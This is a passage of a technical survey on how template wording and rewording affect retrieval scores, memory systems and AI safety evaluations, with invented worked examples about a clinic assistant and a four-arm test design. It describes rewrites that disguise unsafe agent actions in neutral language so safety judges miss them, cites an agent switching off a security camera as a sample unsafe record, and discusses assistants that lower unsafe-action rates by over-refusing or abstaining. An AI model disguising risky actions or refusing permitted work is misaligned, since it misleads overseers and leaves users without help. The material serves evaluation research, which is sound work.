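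On ARC, the rewrites left the answer options unchanged. A model trained on the questions and correct answers gained 49 points on the published versions and 51 on the rewrites, so comparing the two scores did not reveal the training. When the rewrites changed the options too, the gain was about 20 points over four training runs. Opoku and Banahene conclude that their results put an upper limit on how much the five models gained from the exact published wording, but don't show that the models are uncontaminated.

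A rewrite that removes the cue can also miss part of a template artefact, for example when a dense retriever responds to a paraphrase of the cue. A's 21-point loss could therefore be smaller than the template's contribution.

### Reading the pattern of results

| Result | Likely explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Both rewrites lower the score by a similar amount | The system is sensitive to rewording, or both rewrites are faulty | Items on which several systems fail after the control rewrite |
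| Only the cue-removing rewrite lowers the score | The system relied on the cue | Whether the cue-removing rewrites are harder in another way, and how many templates show the loss |
| Neither rewrite lowers the score | The system didn't need the cue, the rewrite left some of it in, or the test was too small | The template-only retriever's score on the rewritten items, and the smallest loss the test could detect |
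| The ranking of systems reverses | One system relied on the cue more than the other | Whether the original order holds on the control rewrites, and whether the systems' cue-specific losses differ significantly |

Results often combine these patterns, as retriever A's do.

A large artefact need not change a ranking. If a cue adds 20 points to every system's score, the order stays the same. Xiao and Cheng found something similar with contamination, which affected some models more than others in only 3 of the 188 combinations of model and benchmark they tested.

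Closely ranked systems can also change places by chance. When Opoku and Banahene drew random sets of 100 from their 200 GSM8K questions, the order of the five models matched the full set's order only 62% of the time.

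## What happened to retrieval scores when the wording changed

Published tests of retrieval rarely pair a cue-removing rewrite with a control rewrite. Most change the wording in one way and compare scores before and after, which can't isolate the effect of a cue. Some studies reword the stored entries and others reword the questions, while some benchmarks use requests that never shared any wording with the gold entry.

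### Rewording the stored entries

*Entity-Collision* tests whether a retriever can pick out one entry among several about the same name. Each of its 32 made-up names has one gold entry, such as "*name* uses git for tool", and up to 15 distractors that differ only in the answer, such as "*name* uses docker for tool". Every entry about a name shares the same words with the question, so BM25 can do no better than chance. With 16 entries per name, it should rank the gold entry first 6.25% of the time.

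A second retriever then supplies half of the ranking score, and the gain is the resulting rise in recall@1. One such retriever compares three-letter sequences (trigrams), and another is MiniLM, a small dense retriever. The main results use one sentence pattern, and a rerun uses at least four patterns per fact. The table gives the gains in percentage points with 16 entries per name, followed by 95% intervals.

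| Questions about | Retriever added | Gain with one pattern | Gain with varied patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Trigram | 4.3 (1.2 to 7.4) | 2.3 (−0.6 to 5.3) |
| Tools | MiniLM | 4.3 (doubtful) | 9.6 (7.0 to 12.1) |
| Services | Trigram | 5.7 (2.5 to 8.8) | 3.7 (1.2 to 6.2) |
| Services | MiniLM | 10.4 (7.6 to 13.1) | 10.5 (7.8 to 13.3) |

On tools, the trigram retriever's gain became indistinguishable from zero, while MiniLM's apparently more than doubled. MiniLM's increase is doubtful because its starting gain of 4.3 points is identical to the trigram retriever's, which suggests a copying error. BGE-large, a bigger dense retriever, gained 5.7 points on the same questions, and *Entity-Collision* reports that BGE-large did at least 2.7 points worse than MiniLM. That would put MiniLM's starting gain at 8.4 points or more, so its gain probably changed little.

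The trigram retriever's loss is also uncertain, because its gain dropped by only 2.0 points and the two intervals overlap widely. With eight entries per name, however, a gain of 6.6 points also became indistinguishable from zero. On services, the gain shrank but stayed above zero. *Entity-Collision* attributes the remaining gain to answers such as "aws" and "gcp", whose letter sequences stand out in any sentence.

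MiniLM's result on services is the clearest case of a score that held. But if the two runs were independent, the interval for the change would extend almost 4 points either way, so a loss of more than a third of the original gain is still possible.

The fixed sentence made retrieval easier by leaving the answer as the only difference between entries about the same name. It appeared in every entry, so varying it in the rerun did not remove a template cue. Instead, the varied sentences added differences unrelated to the answer, which affect the scores of a retriever that counts letter sequences. Real notes vary in the same way, so the results with varied sentences are a better guide to performance in use.

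It is hard to say what ability the gains measure, because the protocol's question, "what does *name* use for *tag*?", fits "git" and "docker" equally well. Even a good retriever therefore has no basis for ranking the right entry higher, so the results are better evidence about sensitivity to wording than about memory.

Ordinary variation in wording can move a score by several points even without a template cue. Yelamanchi (2026) measured this in *Reference Wording Shapes Retrieval of Robot Task Instructions* using RLBench, a robotics benchmark that describes each task in several ways, such as "open box" and "grasp the lid and open the box". Yelamanchi took 296 descriptions of 62 tasks, stored one randomly chosen description per task, used the rest as requests, and repeated this 80 times.

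BM25 ranked the right task first for 55.6% of requests on average, with scores from 51.1% to 62.1% across draws. A retriever that compares sequences of three to five letters averaged 61.3%, with scores from 55.2% to 66.8%. BM25's standard deviation was 2.5 points, so its scores on two random draws would typically differ by about 3 points. If BM25 loses 3 points after a builder rewords a store once, the drop may therefore be only random variation between draws. The spread may overstate the effect of the store, though, because each draw also changed which descriptions served as requests.

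Comparing two retrievers on the same draw was more reliable. The letter-based retriever beat BM25 in 79 of the 80 draws and tied in the other. The ranking did change between retrievers with closer scores. When the store held the first description listed for each task, a mixture of word and letter matching scored 63.8%, compared with 62.9% for letter matching alone. Over the 80 draws, the mixture averaged 60.9%, slightly below the 61.3% for letter matching alone.

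Yelamanchi also added a second description of each task to the store and kept the requests the same. BM25's score rose from 54.0% to 64.2%, the largest gain of the five retrievers, so the extra description removed about a fifth of its errors.

Letter matching did well here but poorly with varied sentences in *Entity-Collision*. This is probably because descriptions of different robot tasks usually differ in several words, whereas the competing entries in *Entity-Collision* differ only in the answer. All five of Yelamanchi's retrievers rely on counts of words or letters, so the results may not extend to dense retrievers.

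### Rewording the questions

*The Copy Ceiling* (O'Hare, 2026) reports a much larger fall when the questions were reworded. O'Hare tested a system that answers questions from an ontology, a collection of 8,146 concepts and the relations between them. The system matches the words of a question against the concepts' titles and adds the matching entries to the language model's prompt. O'Hare measured exposure, the average share of the correct answer's names that appear in the text shown to the model.

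Exposure, the share of questions whose answers a model could have copied from its prompt, was 0.964 for 510 questions derived from the ontology. When O'Hare rephrased questions to avoid the ontology's vocabulary, exposure fell by about two thirds, to 0.328.

The scores on the original questions did not reveal this weakness. Ten language models named an average of 26.5% of the correct items without the system and about 92% with it. Copying out the retrieved text would have scored 96.4%, so the models improved because title matching had already found the answers.

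Part of this fall may not be a template artefact, because an expert would probably type some of the ontology's technical terms anyway. Without a control rewrite, the two figures also can't show how much of the fall came from rephrasing in general.

The system had a backup dense search, which O'Hare left off in the experiments. The backup runs only when title matching finds nothing, and O'Hare calculated that this would have happened for 2 of 506 questions. A rephrased question presumably still matches some title, so the system retrieves the wrong entry instead of none. In Dana's clinic, the request without "safety constraint" would still match the note about morning appointments through her name, so such a backup would not run.

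Rewording should matter less when only the questions come from templates. *QO-BENCH* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has 785 questions about corporate events, generated from 18 templates. One question asks which firms were buyers in mergers and acquisitions announced in both 2012 and 2022. Journalists wrote the 22,984 news articles in the store without these templates, so there is no particular reason for the questions' fixed phrasing to match the gold articles. Dates and event types can match, but they are part of what the question asks.

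Showing that a score holds after rewording takes more questions than a builder might expect. In an invented example, a builder rewords five questions from each of the 18 templates, 90 in all, and the average score rises by 1 point. If the change per question has a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error is 30/√90, or 3.2 points, and the 95% interval runs from −5 to +7. The test rules out a 10-point loss but not a 5-point one. Narrowing the interval to 2 points either way would take about 860 questions, more than the benchmark contains.

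Questions from the same template may also respond similarly to rewording. If the correlation between their responses is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 0.2 × 4, or 1.8, and the interval widens to between −7 and +9. Adding new templates would then narrow the interval more than adding the same number of questions to existing templates.

A stable score on this benchmark could also hide worse retrieval. Its "recall" is the share of correct items in the system's final answer, not the share of gold articles retrieved. Zhang and colleagues found that a model still made many errors when it was given the right articles. If a model would get a question completely wrong even with those articles, failing to retrieve them can't lower its score. A builder who wants to know how rewording affects retrieval therefore has to measure retrieval separately.

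### Requests that never shared the wording

The benchmark in *Keep It InMind* has no shared phrase to remove, because its requests depend on facts they never mention, as the macaron recipe depends on the nut allergy. Li and colleagues placed each fact in a long conversation and let 38 more sessions pass before making the request. GPT-5-mini wrote the answers in every condition. These are some of the results for the 125 indirect requests:

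| Condition | Fact reached the model | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fact placed directly in the prompt | 100.0% | 84.0% |
| Plain dense retriever, text-embedding-3-large | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| MemoryOS, the best of six memory systems | 7.2% | 14.4% |
| Plain BM25 | 3.2% | 9.6% |
| Plain dense retriever, MiniLM | 0.8% | 9.6% |

The 84.0% score involved no retrieval, so it isn't a memory system's score. The best score among set-ups that had to retrieve the fact after the request arrived was 16.0%, from a plain dense retriever. All six dedicated memory systems scored lower.

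Even these low scores overstate what retrieval contributed. MiniLM retrieved the fact in one of the 125 tasks, but the model answered 12 correctly. The model gave at least 11 of those answers without the fact, perhaps because it sometimes gives a suitable warning regardless of who the user is.

The dedicated memory systems also did much better on direct questions. A-Mem, another of the six systems, answered every direct question correctly with text-embedding-3-large, but only 9.6% of the indirect requests. Asking about an allergy and asking for a recipe are different tasks, so this comparison isn't a rewrite stress test.

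BM25 and MiniLM scored low partly because Li and colleagues had used them to discard obvious matches when selecting items. But text-embedding-3-large, which was not used in the selection and has vectors eight times as long as MiniLM's, still retrieved the fact in only 6.4% of tasks. Switching the six memory systems to it improved retrieval for all of them, but the best reached only 12.0%. The knowledge that links macarons to a nut allergy is in neither the request nor the note.

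Li and colleagues recovered most of the loss by keeping a profile of the user's facts in view before the request arrived, which let the model answer 68.8% of requests correctly. Accuracy still fell short of 84.0%, so keeping a profile causes some failures itself, but most of the failures came from having to retrieve the fact.

Language models have a similar difficulty when they search a long text themselves. In *NoLiMa*, the text might include a planted sentence about a character who lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might be which character has been to Dresden. To answer correctly, the model has to use the fact that the opera house is in Dresden. In texts of about 32,000 tokens, 11 of the 13 models tested scored less than half their short-text baseline. GPT-4o did better than most but still fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

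The high baselines show that the models could usually connect the question to the planted sentence in a short text. At the same text lengths, the task was much easier when the two shared words again, which suggests that the missing overlap was an important cause of the lower scores. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show how well the best current models would do.

*Entity-Collision* also found related evidence in LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions about long chat histories. Adding vector similarity to BM25 raised recall@1 by 24 to 32 points in the quarters of questions with low word overlap, and had no detectable effect where overlap was high. The quarters may differ in other ways too, but if templates raise the overlap in a benchmark, the benchmark may understate how useful a dense retriever would be to people who choose their own words.

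### Changing only the layout

A memory system's score can also rise because its entries are easier for the language model to read. In *Presentation, Not Mechanism*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied records that people revise, such as software discussions and Wikipedia articles. They were especially interested in values that change and later change back, for example from 30 seconds to 60 and back to 30. Marking superseded entries in the store as deprecated should help the model tell which value is current.

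Jiang and colleagues' RevisionLedger system records how entries relate to one another and which are deprecated. On questions about values that had changed back, it was right 18.2 percentage points more often than a baseline with the same facts and dates but no such records. However, RevisionLedger also presented the facts in time order with labelled fields, so the researchers built a control that kept this layout but turned off the deprecation records.

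| Comparison | Intended to measure | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Control minus baseline | Layout | 15.9 (11.4 to 20.7) |
| RevisionLedger minus control | Detailed deprecation records | 2.5 (−0.5 to 5.7) |
| Simpler store minus control | Marking entries only as current or superseded | 8.7 (4.6 to 13.0) |

Layout accounts for most of RevisionLedger's apparent advantage. Deprecation still matters, since the simpler store beat the control, but the detailed records had no detectable benefit on these questions. A second judging model gave nearly the same three differences: 16.4, 2.1 and 9.8 points.

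When the layout puts entries in time order, a model can find the current value by taking the last one, without any deprecation marks. The 15.9 points may therefore reflect some help with identifying the current value, as well as easier reading.

The questions were also hard to classify. An expert who checked a sample found that about half of the cases a language model had labelled as changing back did not change back. On the 25 confirmed cases, RevisionLedger's total advantage was 30.4 points, of which the detailed records contributed 3.6 (−2.7 to 9.8). The main intervals may also be too narrow, because the 439 comparisons come from only 99 questions, each put to several models.

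Jiang and colleagues' results show why a builder who rewords stored entries should keep the layout fixed. If a rewrite also changes the order of the notes or drops their field labels, the answers may get worse even though the retriever finds the same entries. Jiang and colleagues did not reword the requests, so their results don't measure the effect of a template cue.

### Why some scores fell further than others

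The effects of rewording are hard to compare across studies because the retrievers, the changes and the number of competing entries all differ.

| Study | What changed | Retrieval method | Competing entries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Hare | Questions | Title matching | 8,146 concepts | Exposure fell from 0.964 to 0.328 |
| *Entity-Collision*, tools | Stored entries | BM25 with trigrams | 16 per name | Gain fell from 4.3 to 2.3 points |
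| *Entity-Collision*, services | Stored entries | BM25 with MiniLM | 16 per name | Gain stayed at about 10 points |
| Yelamanchi | Choice of stored description | BM25 | 62 tasks | Recall@1 ranged from 51.1% to 62.1% |

Scores fell most for a system that matched only titles and were steadiest for one with an added dense retriever. This is consistent with dense retrievers being less sensitive to rewording, but the two studies also changed different texts. O'Hare removed words that linked the question to the right entry, whereas the rerun in *Entity-Collision* kept the name and the answer and varied the sentence around them. A dense retriever might also have scored lower on O'Hare's questions, and a milder rewrite might have affected title matching less.

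None of these comparisons reworded the questions alone, the entries alone, and then both, so they can't show how a cue worked. *TriggerBench* found that adding an unrelated question to the same message sharply reduced retrieval even though the original wording was still there, so other changes to the request can also lower scores.

The effect of competing entries is clearest when the question and the gold entry stay the same. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested two small open models on *NoLiMa*. As the texts grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 36.7% to 17.2% and Qwen3-4B's from 30.6% to 4.0%. On a question-answering task from another long-text benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell only from 86.4% to 77.0% over the same range. The tasks differ in more than word overlap, so the contrast doesn't prove that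 missing overlap makes models more sensitive to length.

That paper's method adjusts how the model encodes the positions of words, depending on the query. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's score to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens and 29.1% at 32,000, so the score still fell by almost half as the text grew.

A loss measured in percentage points can also be misleading when stores differ in size. In *Entity-Collision*, the trigram retriever's gain on tools with the fixed sentence fell from 14.1 points with four entries per name to 6.6 with eight and 4.3 with sixteen. BM25's expected score also fell, from 25% to 12.5% to 6.25%. Relative to that score, the gains were 56%, 53% and 69%, so there is no sign that the trigram retriever became less useful as the store grew.

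Guessing hides losses in the same way. Suppose that removing a cue stops a retriever from finding the gold entry for 20% of requests, so it has to guess. With two entries per store, half of those guesses succeed, and recall@1 falls by 10 points. With sixteen entries, one guess in sixteen succeeds, and recall@1 falls by almost 19 points. The retriever relied on the cue equally in both stores, but the measured loss is about half as large in the smaller one.

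## What a missed retrieval does to safety results

If the clinic's assistant fails to retrieve Dana's allergy note, it may draft the amoxicillin order. A template cue that helps the retriever find the note can therefore make the assistant look safer than it would be in use.

The evidence for this link comes from separate studies. No single study found so far has identified a template in its own paired benchmark, tested reworded items and reported both retrieval and safety results. Huang found a marker that the benchmark's own generator had added and measured its effect on recall, but the test ends before the system acts on the fact it has found. Iscan (2026), in *Learning When to Remember*, tested both reworded requests and harmful uses of memory, but on different cases.

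### From retrieval rate to unsafe actions

Let r be the retrieval rate, the share of cases in which the system retrieves the gold entry. Let u1 be the unsafe-action rate when it does and u0 the rate when it doesn't. Then

unsafe-action rate = r × u1 + (1 − r) × u0

In an invented example, the assistant acts unsafely in 10% of cases when it has the note (u1) and 60% when it doesn't (u0). If the retrieval rate r is 0.90, the unsafe-action rate is 0.09 + 0.06, or 15%. If rewording lowers r to 0.65, the unsafe-action rate rises to 0.065 + 0.21, or 27.5%. Each percentage point drop in r adds half a point to the unsafe-action rate, because u0 is 50 points higher than u1.

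These are hypothetical retriever A's retrieval rates on its original items and its cue-removing rewrites. On the control rewrites, r was 0.86, which gives an unsafe-action rate of 17%. General sensitivity to rewording therefore accounts for 2 points of the 12.5-point increase, and the cue accounts for the other 10.5. With retriever B, the same assistant's unsafe-action rate would rise from 20% to 22.5%. With A it rises from 15% to 27.5%, so the assistant looks safer with A than with B on the original items but less safe once the cue is removed.

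The harm from a missed retrieval depends on the gap between u0 and u1. An assistant that asks about allergies before every prescription has a low u0, so a missed note does little harm. A missed note makes no difference to an assistant that ignores its notes, but its unsafe-action rate is high with or without the note.

The choices available to the model also affect u0. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) tested models on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, with memories that lacked the information needed for the right exchange. Removing the safe option stopped three of the four frontier models from escalating such cases. GPT-5.4 then made the wrong exchange 79% of the time, and Grok 4.3 92%. A u0 measured with an "ask the doctor" button may therefore be far too low for a system without one.

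In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), agents that inherited an outdated constraint achieved the favourable outcome about as often as they retrieved the current record. When they chose their own checks, they retrieved the record in 36 of 150 episodes, and the favourable outcome also occurred in 36. When they had to check the critical record, they retrieved it in all 150, and the favourable outcome occurred in 146. When they had to make a non-critical check instead, both counts were only 21, so extra checking didn't help unless it retrieved the right record.

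*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested memory systems that can still return a fact after someone has revoked it. Two systems, Graphiti and Mem0, left the model to choose between contradictory facts, and their unsafe-action rates were 44.2% and 42.1%. Of the 81 matched conditions, Graphiti did worse in 10, Mem0 did worse in 7 and the rest were tied. When the retrieval policy changed within one system, the results differed in 39 conditions, always in the same direction. Both results fit the formula's prediction, although the first comparison could have missed a moderate difference. With only 17 untied conditions, the split would have had to reach 13 to 4 to be significant.

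### When the cue also warns the model

The formula is exact when r, u1 and u0 all come from the same set of results. It can be wrong when a builder measures u1 and u0 on the original items and applies them to reworded ones, because rewording may affect the model as well as the retriever.

The phrase "safety constraint" in Dana's request can warn the model even when the retriever misses the note, which would lower u0. In the note, the same phrase marks the allergy as something to act on, which may lower u1. Suppose that removing the phrase raises u1 from 0.10 to 0.20 and u0 from 0.60 to 0.80. With r at 0.65, the unsafe-action rate becomes 41%, instead of the 27.5% predicted if u0 and u1 had stayed the same. A builder who blamed the whole 26-point increase on retrieval would overstate its share about twofold.

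*RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026) tested whether a model applies a remembered rule. The system had retrieved the rule in these tests, and changing only how it presented the rule closed most of the performance gap. The original set has 20 scenarios for each kind of test, so the paper does not interpret differences below about 15 points.

When the retriever misses the right entry, it usually returns others, which can also do harm. *When Retrieval Helps* (2026) tested a model on mental-health questions designed to provoke bad answers. Retrieving material for every question raised the average failure rate. Retrieving selectively, for only 7.5% of the questions, gave the same rate as no retrieval. A builder estimating u0 should therefore give the model the distractors it would really receive, because an empty store may produce a different rate.

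### A test with four arms

To separate the cue's effect on retrieval from its effect on the model, the builder runs every item in four conditions. The system either retrieves entries normally or is given the gold entry, and in each case the cue is either present or absent. The builder should use the control rewrite when the cue is present and the cue-removing rewrite when it is absent.

For the arms with a supplied entry, the builder checks whether the retriever's results include the gold entry. If they don't, the builder replaces the lowest-ranked result with the gold entry, so the model still reads the same number of entries.

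The unsafe-action rates from the invented example would look like this:

| | Cue present | Cue absent | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal retrieval | 15% | 41% | 26 points |
| Gold entry supplied | 10% | 20% | 10 points |

The model has the note in both arms of the bottom row, so those 10 points come from how it handles the new wording. The gap between the rows shows the points lost to missed retrievals, and it grows from 5 to 21.

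The retrieval log makes it possible to split that 16-point growth into two parts. With u1 and u0 held at their original values, the fall in r from 0.90 to 0.65 accounts for 12.5 points. The other 3.5 arise because each miss now raises the risk by 60 points instead of 50. This breakdown assumes that the model would handle the missed notes as well as the retrieved ones if it received them.

If the cue had helped only the retriever, the bottom row would have stayed at 10%. If it had only warned the model, and had done so equally with or without the note, both rows would have risen by the same amount.

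*When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) used the supplied-entry half of this design to study a different problem, memories that no longer record who said something. It gave the relevant memory directly to seven models to rule out retrieval as an explanation. It then varied how the memory was presented across 350 cases and their 350 counterparts, scoring 34,300 actions. One version named the source, one omitted it, and another omitted it but added a generic warning. A builder testing Dana's items could add a generic warning, such as "check the notes carefully", as a fifth arm. If it lowered the unsafe-action rate as much as "safety constraint" did, the original phrase was probably working as a warning.

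### Why pair accuracy belongs beside the unsafe-action rate

An assistant can lower its unsafe-action rate simply by refusing more often, and only the pollen members of Dana's pairs reveal the cost.

Suppose one assistant has an unsafe-action rate of 15% on the penicillin members and correctly drafts 90% of the orders on the pollen members. A more cautious assistant has an unsafe-action rate of 5% but correctly drafts only 40% of those orders. If every response on the penicillin members is either right or unsafe, the first assistant's pair accuracy is between 75% and 85%. The second's is at most 40%, even though it acts unsafely a third as often. Reporting accuracy separately for each member would also show the difference.

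Missed retrieval limits pair accuracy, and refusing can't remove that limit. Dana's two requests are identical, so if the retriever misses both notes and returns the same distractors, the model gets the same input for both members of the pair. A model that always gives the same response to the same input can't get both right. A model that responds at random, holding back the order with probability p, gets both right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. A model that always holds back the order would still have an unsafe-action rate of zero on these pairs.

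The same reasoning applies to *SameFact*. Chen and colleagues changed one safety fact within each pair and kept the task, earlier observations, proposed action and all other facts identical. A system that never receives the changed fact therefore has no basis for distinguishing the two members.

*PReMind* (2026), a study of personal memory and visual hazards, reports lopsided results on MSSBench, a test with safe and unsafe situations. Its small base model was right in 84.7% of the safe cases and 11.6% of the unsafe ones. After the study's training, it was right in 89.7% and 11.1%. The average of the two rose by about 2 points, but accuracy on the unsafe cases did not improve, and pair accuracy could not be higher than 11.1%.

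*PReMind* also reports that, on its own test, the first result was a correct entry in 49.5% of cases and the first four results contained every needed entry in 91.7%. In the formula, r must be measured over the number of entries the model reads. Using 49.5% for a model that reads four entries would make retrieval look much worse than it was.

### Reworded requests in a coding agent's memory

Iscan's study began with a coding agent that kept applying old fixes to new errors. For example, a locked database and an unfinished database update produced almost the same error messages but needed different repairs. Iscan built a controller that decides whether a retrieved fix is safe enough to show the agent, and shows nothing if it isn't.

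The store held 16 memory records. Iscan tested retrieval with 24 original requests and 96 paraphrases, then tested harmful memory use on 32 other cases, each resembling a stored memory that would have been a mistake to use.

| System | Recall@1, original requests | Recall@1, paraphrases | Harmful memory use, look-alike cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 100% | 78.1% | Not listed |
| Hybrid retriever | 100% | 80.2% | 75.0% |
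| Hybrid retriever that can abstain | 100% | 51.0% | 0% |
| Iscan's full retriever (with the controller for look-alike cases) | 100% | 51.0% | 0% |

The systems were indistinguishable on the original requests but almost 30 points apart on the paraphrases. The two systems with the lowest recall on paraphrases were also the ones that avoided harmful memories. They probably rejected many correct records because rewording had weakened the match. Their score on a measure that gives partial credit for ranking the right record below first place was only 1.1 points higher than their recall@1, so when they did not rank the right record first, they seldom returned it at all.

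The perfect safety score is less impressive than it looks. In a further test of 56 cases, Iscan's controller abstained every time, which was right in 57.1% of cases and wrong in the rest. A controller that never used memory would have had the same result.

The controller did use memory in a replay of past events. It succeeded in 62.5% of them with no harmful memory use, compared with 50.0% success and 17.5% harmful use for the hybrid retriever. But both systems reused verified fixes at the same rate, 25.0%, so the controller's advantage did not come from reusing more of them. When the controller could not abstain, its harmful use rose to 17.5%.

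Because the paraphrases and the look-alike cases are separate sets, the results don't show whether paraphrasing increases harmful memory use. The hybrid retriever put the right record first for 77 of the 96 paraphrases. If it passed its top result to the agent every time, as it did in all 32 look-alike cases, up to 19 paraphrases would have led to a wrong fix. The abstaining systems missed 47 paraphrases but would often have shown the agent nothing.

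The tests also lacked a control rewrite, so they don't show that a template cue caused the drop. Iscan scored harmful use from stored labels without running a live language model and describes the evidence as small-scale.

Iscan's reward subtracts 4 points for a harmful memory and adds 2 for a verified fix, with no direct penalty for missing a useful memory. That makes sense when the agent can still debug the problem itself. A controller with the same reward could be dangerous in Dana's clinic, where abstaining might hide the allergy note.

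### Unsafe actions in harmless-sounding words

A model can also be given all the evidence and still miss the danger when the wording changes. Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Enhancing Agent Safety Judgment*, tested this with a method called ROME. They took 100 records of unsafe agent behaviour from an existing benchmark and had language models rewrite each one in three ways to make the risk less obvious. Other models then labelled the records safe or unsafe.

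The hidden-risk rewrites replace plain descriptions of harm with technical or neutral language. In one record, a user going on holiday asks an agent to save energy, and the agent turns off the front-door security camera. The rewrite describes a "standard energy conservation protocol" in which the camera goes into sleep mode.

Zhang and Zhu added the same 100 safe records to each set of unsafe ones, so any change in a model's score came from the unsafe records. They measured F1, which combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. The last two columns show how often a model wrongly labelled a safe record unsafe.

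| Model | F1, original | F1, hidden risk | F1, hidden risk with retrieved examples | False alarms without examples | False alarms with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 31.5 | 67.9 | 50.0% | 9.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.5 | 63.5 | 86.8 | 32.3% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.8 | 27.0 | 76.1 | 28.3% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.2 | 57.7 | 82.5 | 9.0% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.1 | 42.9 | 55.7 | 21.0% | 2.0% |
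| Qwen3-235B | 51.9 | 42.5 | 66.7 | 37.0% | 22.0% |

Hidden-risk rewrites lowered every model's F1 by between 9.4 and 22.5 points. Labelling every record in this test unsafe would give an F1 of 66.7, barely below the 67.9 that GPT-4o scored when given examples. But GPT-4o caught 56% of the unsafe records with few false alarms, while labelling everything unsafe would catch all of them and also reject every safe record.

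The other two kinds of rewrite had mixed effects. One made the context ambiguous, and the other added urgency or a claim of authority. With the urgency and authority rewrites, Claude 3.7 Sonnet caught 99% of the unsafe records, and its F1 rose from 77.5 to 86.0. The added urgency or authority may have made the records look suspicious, in which case the rewrites replaced one cue with another. For Qwen3-235B on the ambiguous records, the paper reports F1 scores of both 57.1 and 46.3, so it's unclear whether the score rose or fell.

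The retrieved examples come from a second method, ARISE. A model first describes the record's central risk in a short search query, so the search depends less on the disguised wording. ARISE then retrieves the three most similar of 2,000 worked safety judgements and adds them to the prompt.

These examples raised F1 on the hidden-risk records for all six models, in every case above the model's original score without examples. But they also raised scores on the original records, so the change in the gap between the original and hidden-risk records is a fairer test of what they restored. With the examples, the gap shrank from 18.8 points to 5.4 for DeepSeek-V3, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on the hidden-risk records than on the originals. But for Qwen3-8B, the gap grew from 12.2 to 18.9 points because the examples helped more with the original records.

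Retrieval was only partly responsible for ARISE's gains. On the hidden-risk records, GPT-4o's score rose from 31.5 to 50.2 with three fixed examples, and to 54.7 when Zhang and Zhu took the majority vote of five answers generated without examples. Voting alone thus produced almost two thirds of ARISE's gain.

Mislabelled examples could be worse than none. When Zhang and Zhu swapped the "safe" and "unsafe" labels on the retrieved cases, Qwen3-8B scored 24.1 on the hidden-risk records, compared with 42.9 with no examples.

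Some rewrites may have made an unsafe request safe. One original record is a plain request for instructions on jailbreaking an iPhone. In the rewrite, a cybersecurity student wants to do it for a class project on an isolated test phone, and it's debatable whether helping is still unsafe. An automated reviewer checked that the risk remained. Three human experts also reviewed all 300 rewrites, but for difficulty, category and plausibility. If a rewrite made the action safe, a model that said so would lose points for a correct answer.

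ROME also had no control rewrite, and the hidden-risk versions changed an average of 4.7 turns per record, so we can't attribute the drop in F1 to the missing risk words alone. ROME is evidence about u1 in the formula, because the models always had the whole record and never had to retrieve the decisive fact.

Newer models did better but still missed some of the hidden risks. GPT-5 caught 71% of them, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 75.5%, GPT-5.2 caught 84% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 91.8%. Zhang and Zhu ran these models only on the unsafe records, so the results don't show how many safe records the models would have flagged.

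### A case where paraphrasing changed little

The strongest contrary evidence comes from *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether assistants misuse what they remember about a user. An assistant fails a leakage case if it brings an irrelevant memory into its answer, such as a fear of deep water when the user wants an ocean documentary. It fails a sycophancy case if it endorses a belief the user has expressed before instead of answering objectively. A case counted as a failure if any of three responses failed. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53% for leakage and about 98% for sycophancy.

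The benchmark's builders had searched for memories and requests that reliably caused failures, and their search could vary the phrasing. It might therefore have settled on wording that happened to trigger the models. To check, Pulipaka and colleagues paraphrased the requests in a 50-case sample:

| Model | Type of failure | Original | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Leakage | 36% | 34% |
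| Llama 4 Maverick | Leakage | 70% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Leakage | 68% | 76% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Sycophancy | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | Sycophancy | 52% | 52% |

The largest of these changes is a net difference of four cases out of 50, and the changes go in both directions. Pulipaka and colleagues conclude that the failures don't depend on particular phrases. In a separate experiment, they replaced the memories with ones from other cases, and sycophancy failures fell by 53 to 88 points, so the content of the memories evidently mattered far more than the wording of the user's request.

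The paraphrase check didn't test missed retrieval, though, because the assistant received all of the user's memories in its prompt. This meant r was always 1 and rewording couldn't hide a memory from the model. The stable rates are evidence that a paraphrase needn't change how a model uses a memory in its prompt. ROME's hidden-risk rewrites did change the models' judgements, but they were written to disguise the danger, whereas these paraphrases were meant to preserve the meaning.

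Pulipaka and colleagues tested retrieval separately by giving the assistant only memories whose vectors were similar enough to the request's. They also measured failures to use helpful memories, such as a dietary restriction when the user wants a restaurant. Raising the similarity threshold from 0 to 0.6 had these average effects:

| Type of failure | Threshold 0 | Threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | 50% | 0% |
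| Sycophancy | 88% | 14% |
| Not using a helpful memory | 20% | 97% |

For leakage and sycophancy, missing a memory makes the assistant safer, because the memory itself causes the failure. Someone who looked only at those two rows would choose the strict threshold. Dana's allergy belongs in the third row, where, with the same threshold, the assistant could properly use almost none of the memories it needed.

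## How safety scores change when test prompts are reworded

Many safety tests, like the paraphrase check in *PersistBench*, involve no retrieval. The tester sends a harmful request and checks whether the model refuses.

A template can distort a safety score because the model may respond to the familiar form of the prompt. If the model learned in training to refuse requests in that form, it may refuse them in the test but comply when someone words them differently. The form may also provoke unsafe answers, making the model look less safe than it is in use.

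### Five wordings of the same request

Safety benchmarks usually give each harmful request in one wording. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, tested what this misses. They took 370 requests from HarmBench and AdvBench, two public collections of harmful requests, and made four new versions of each:

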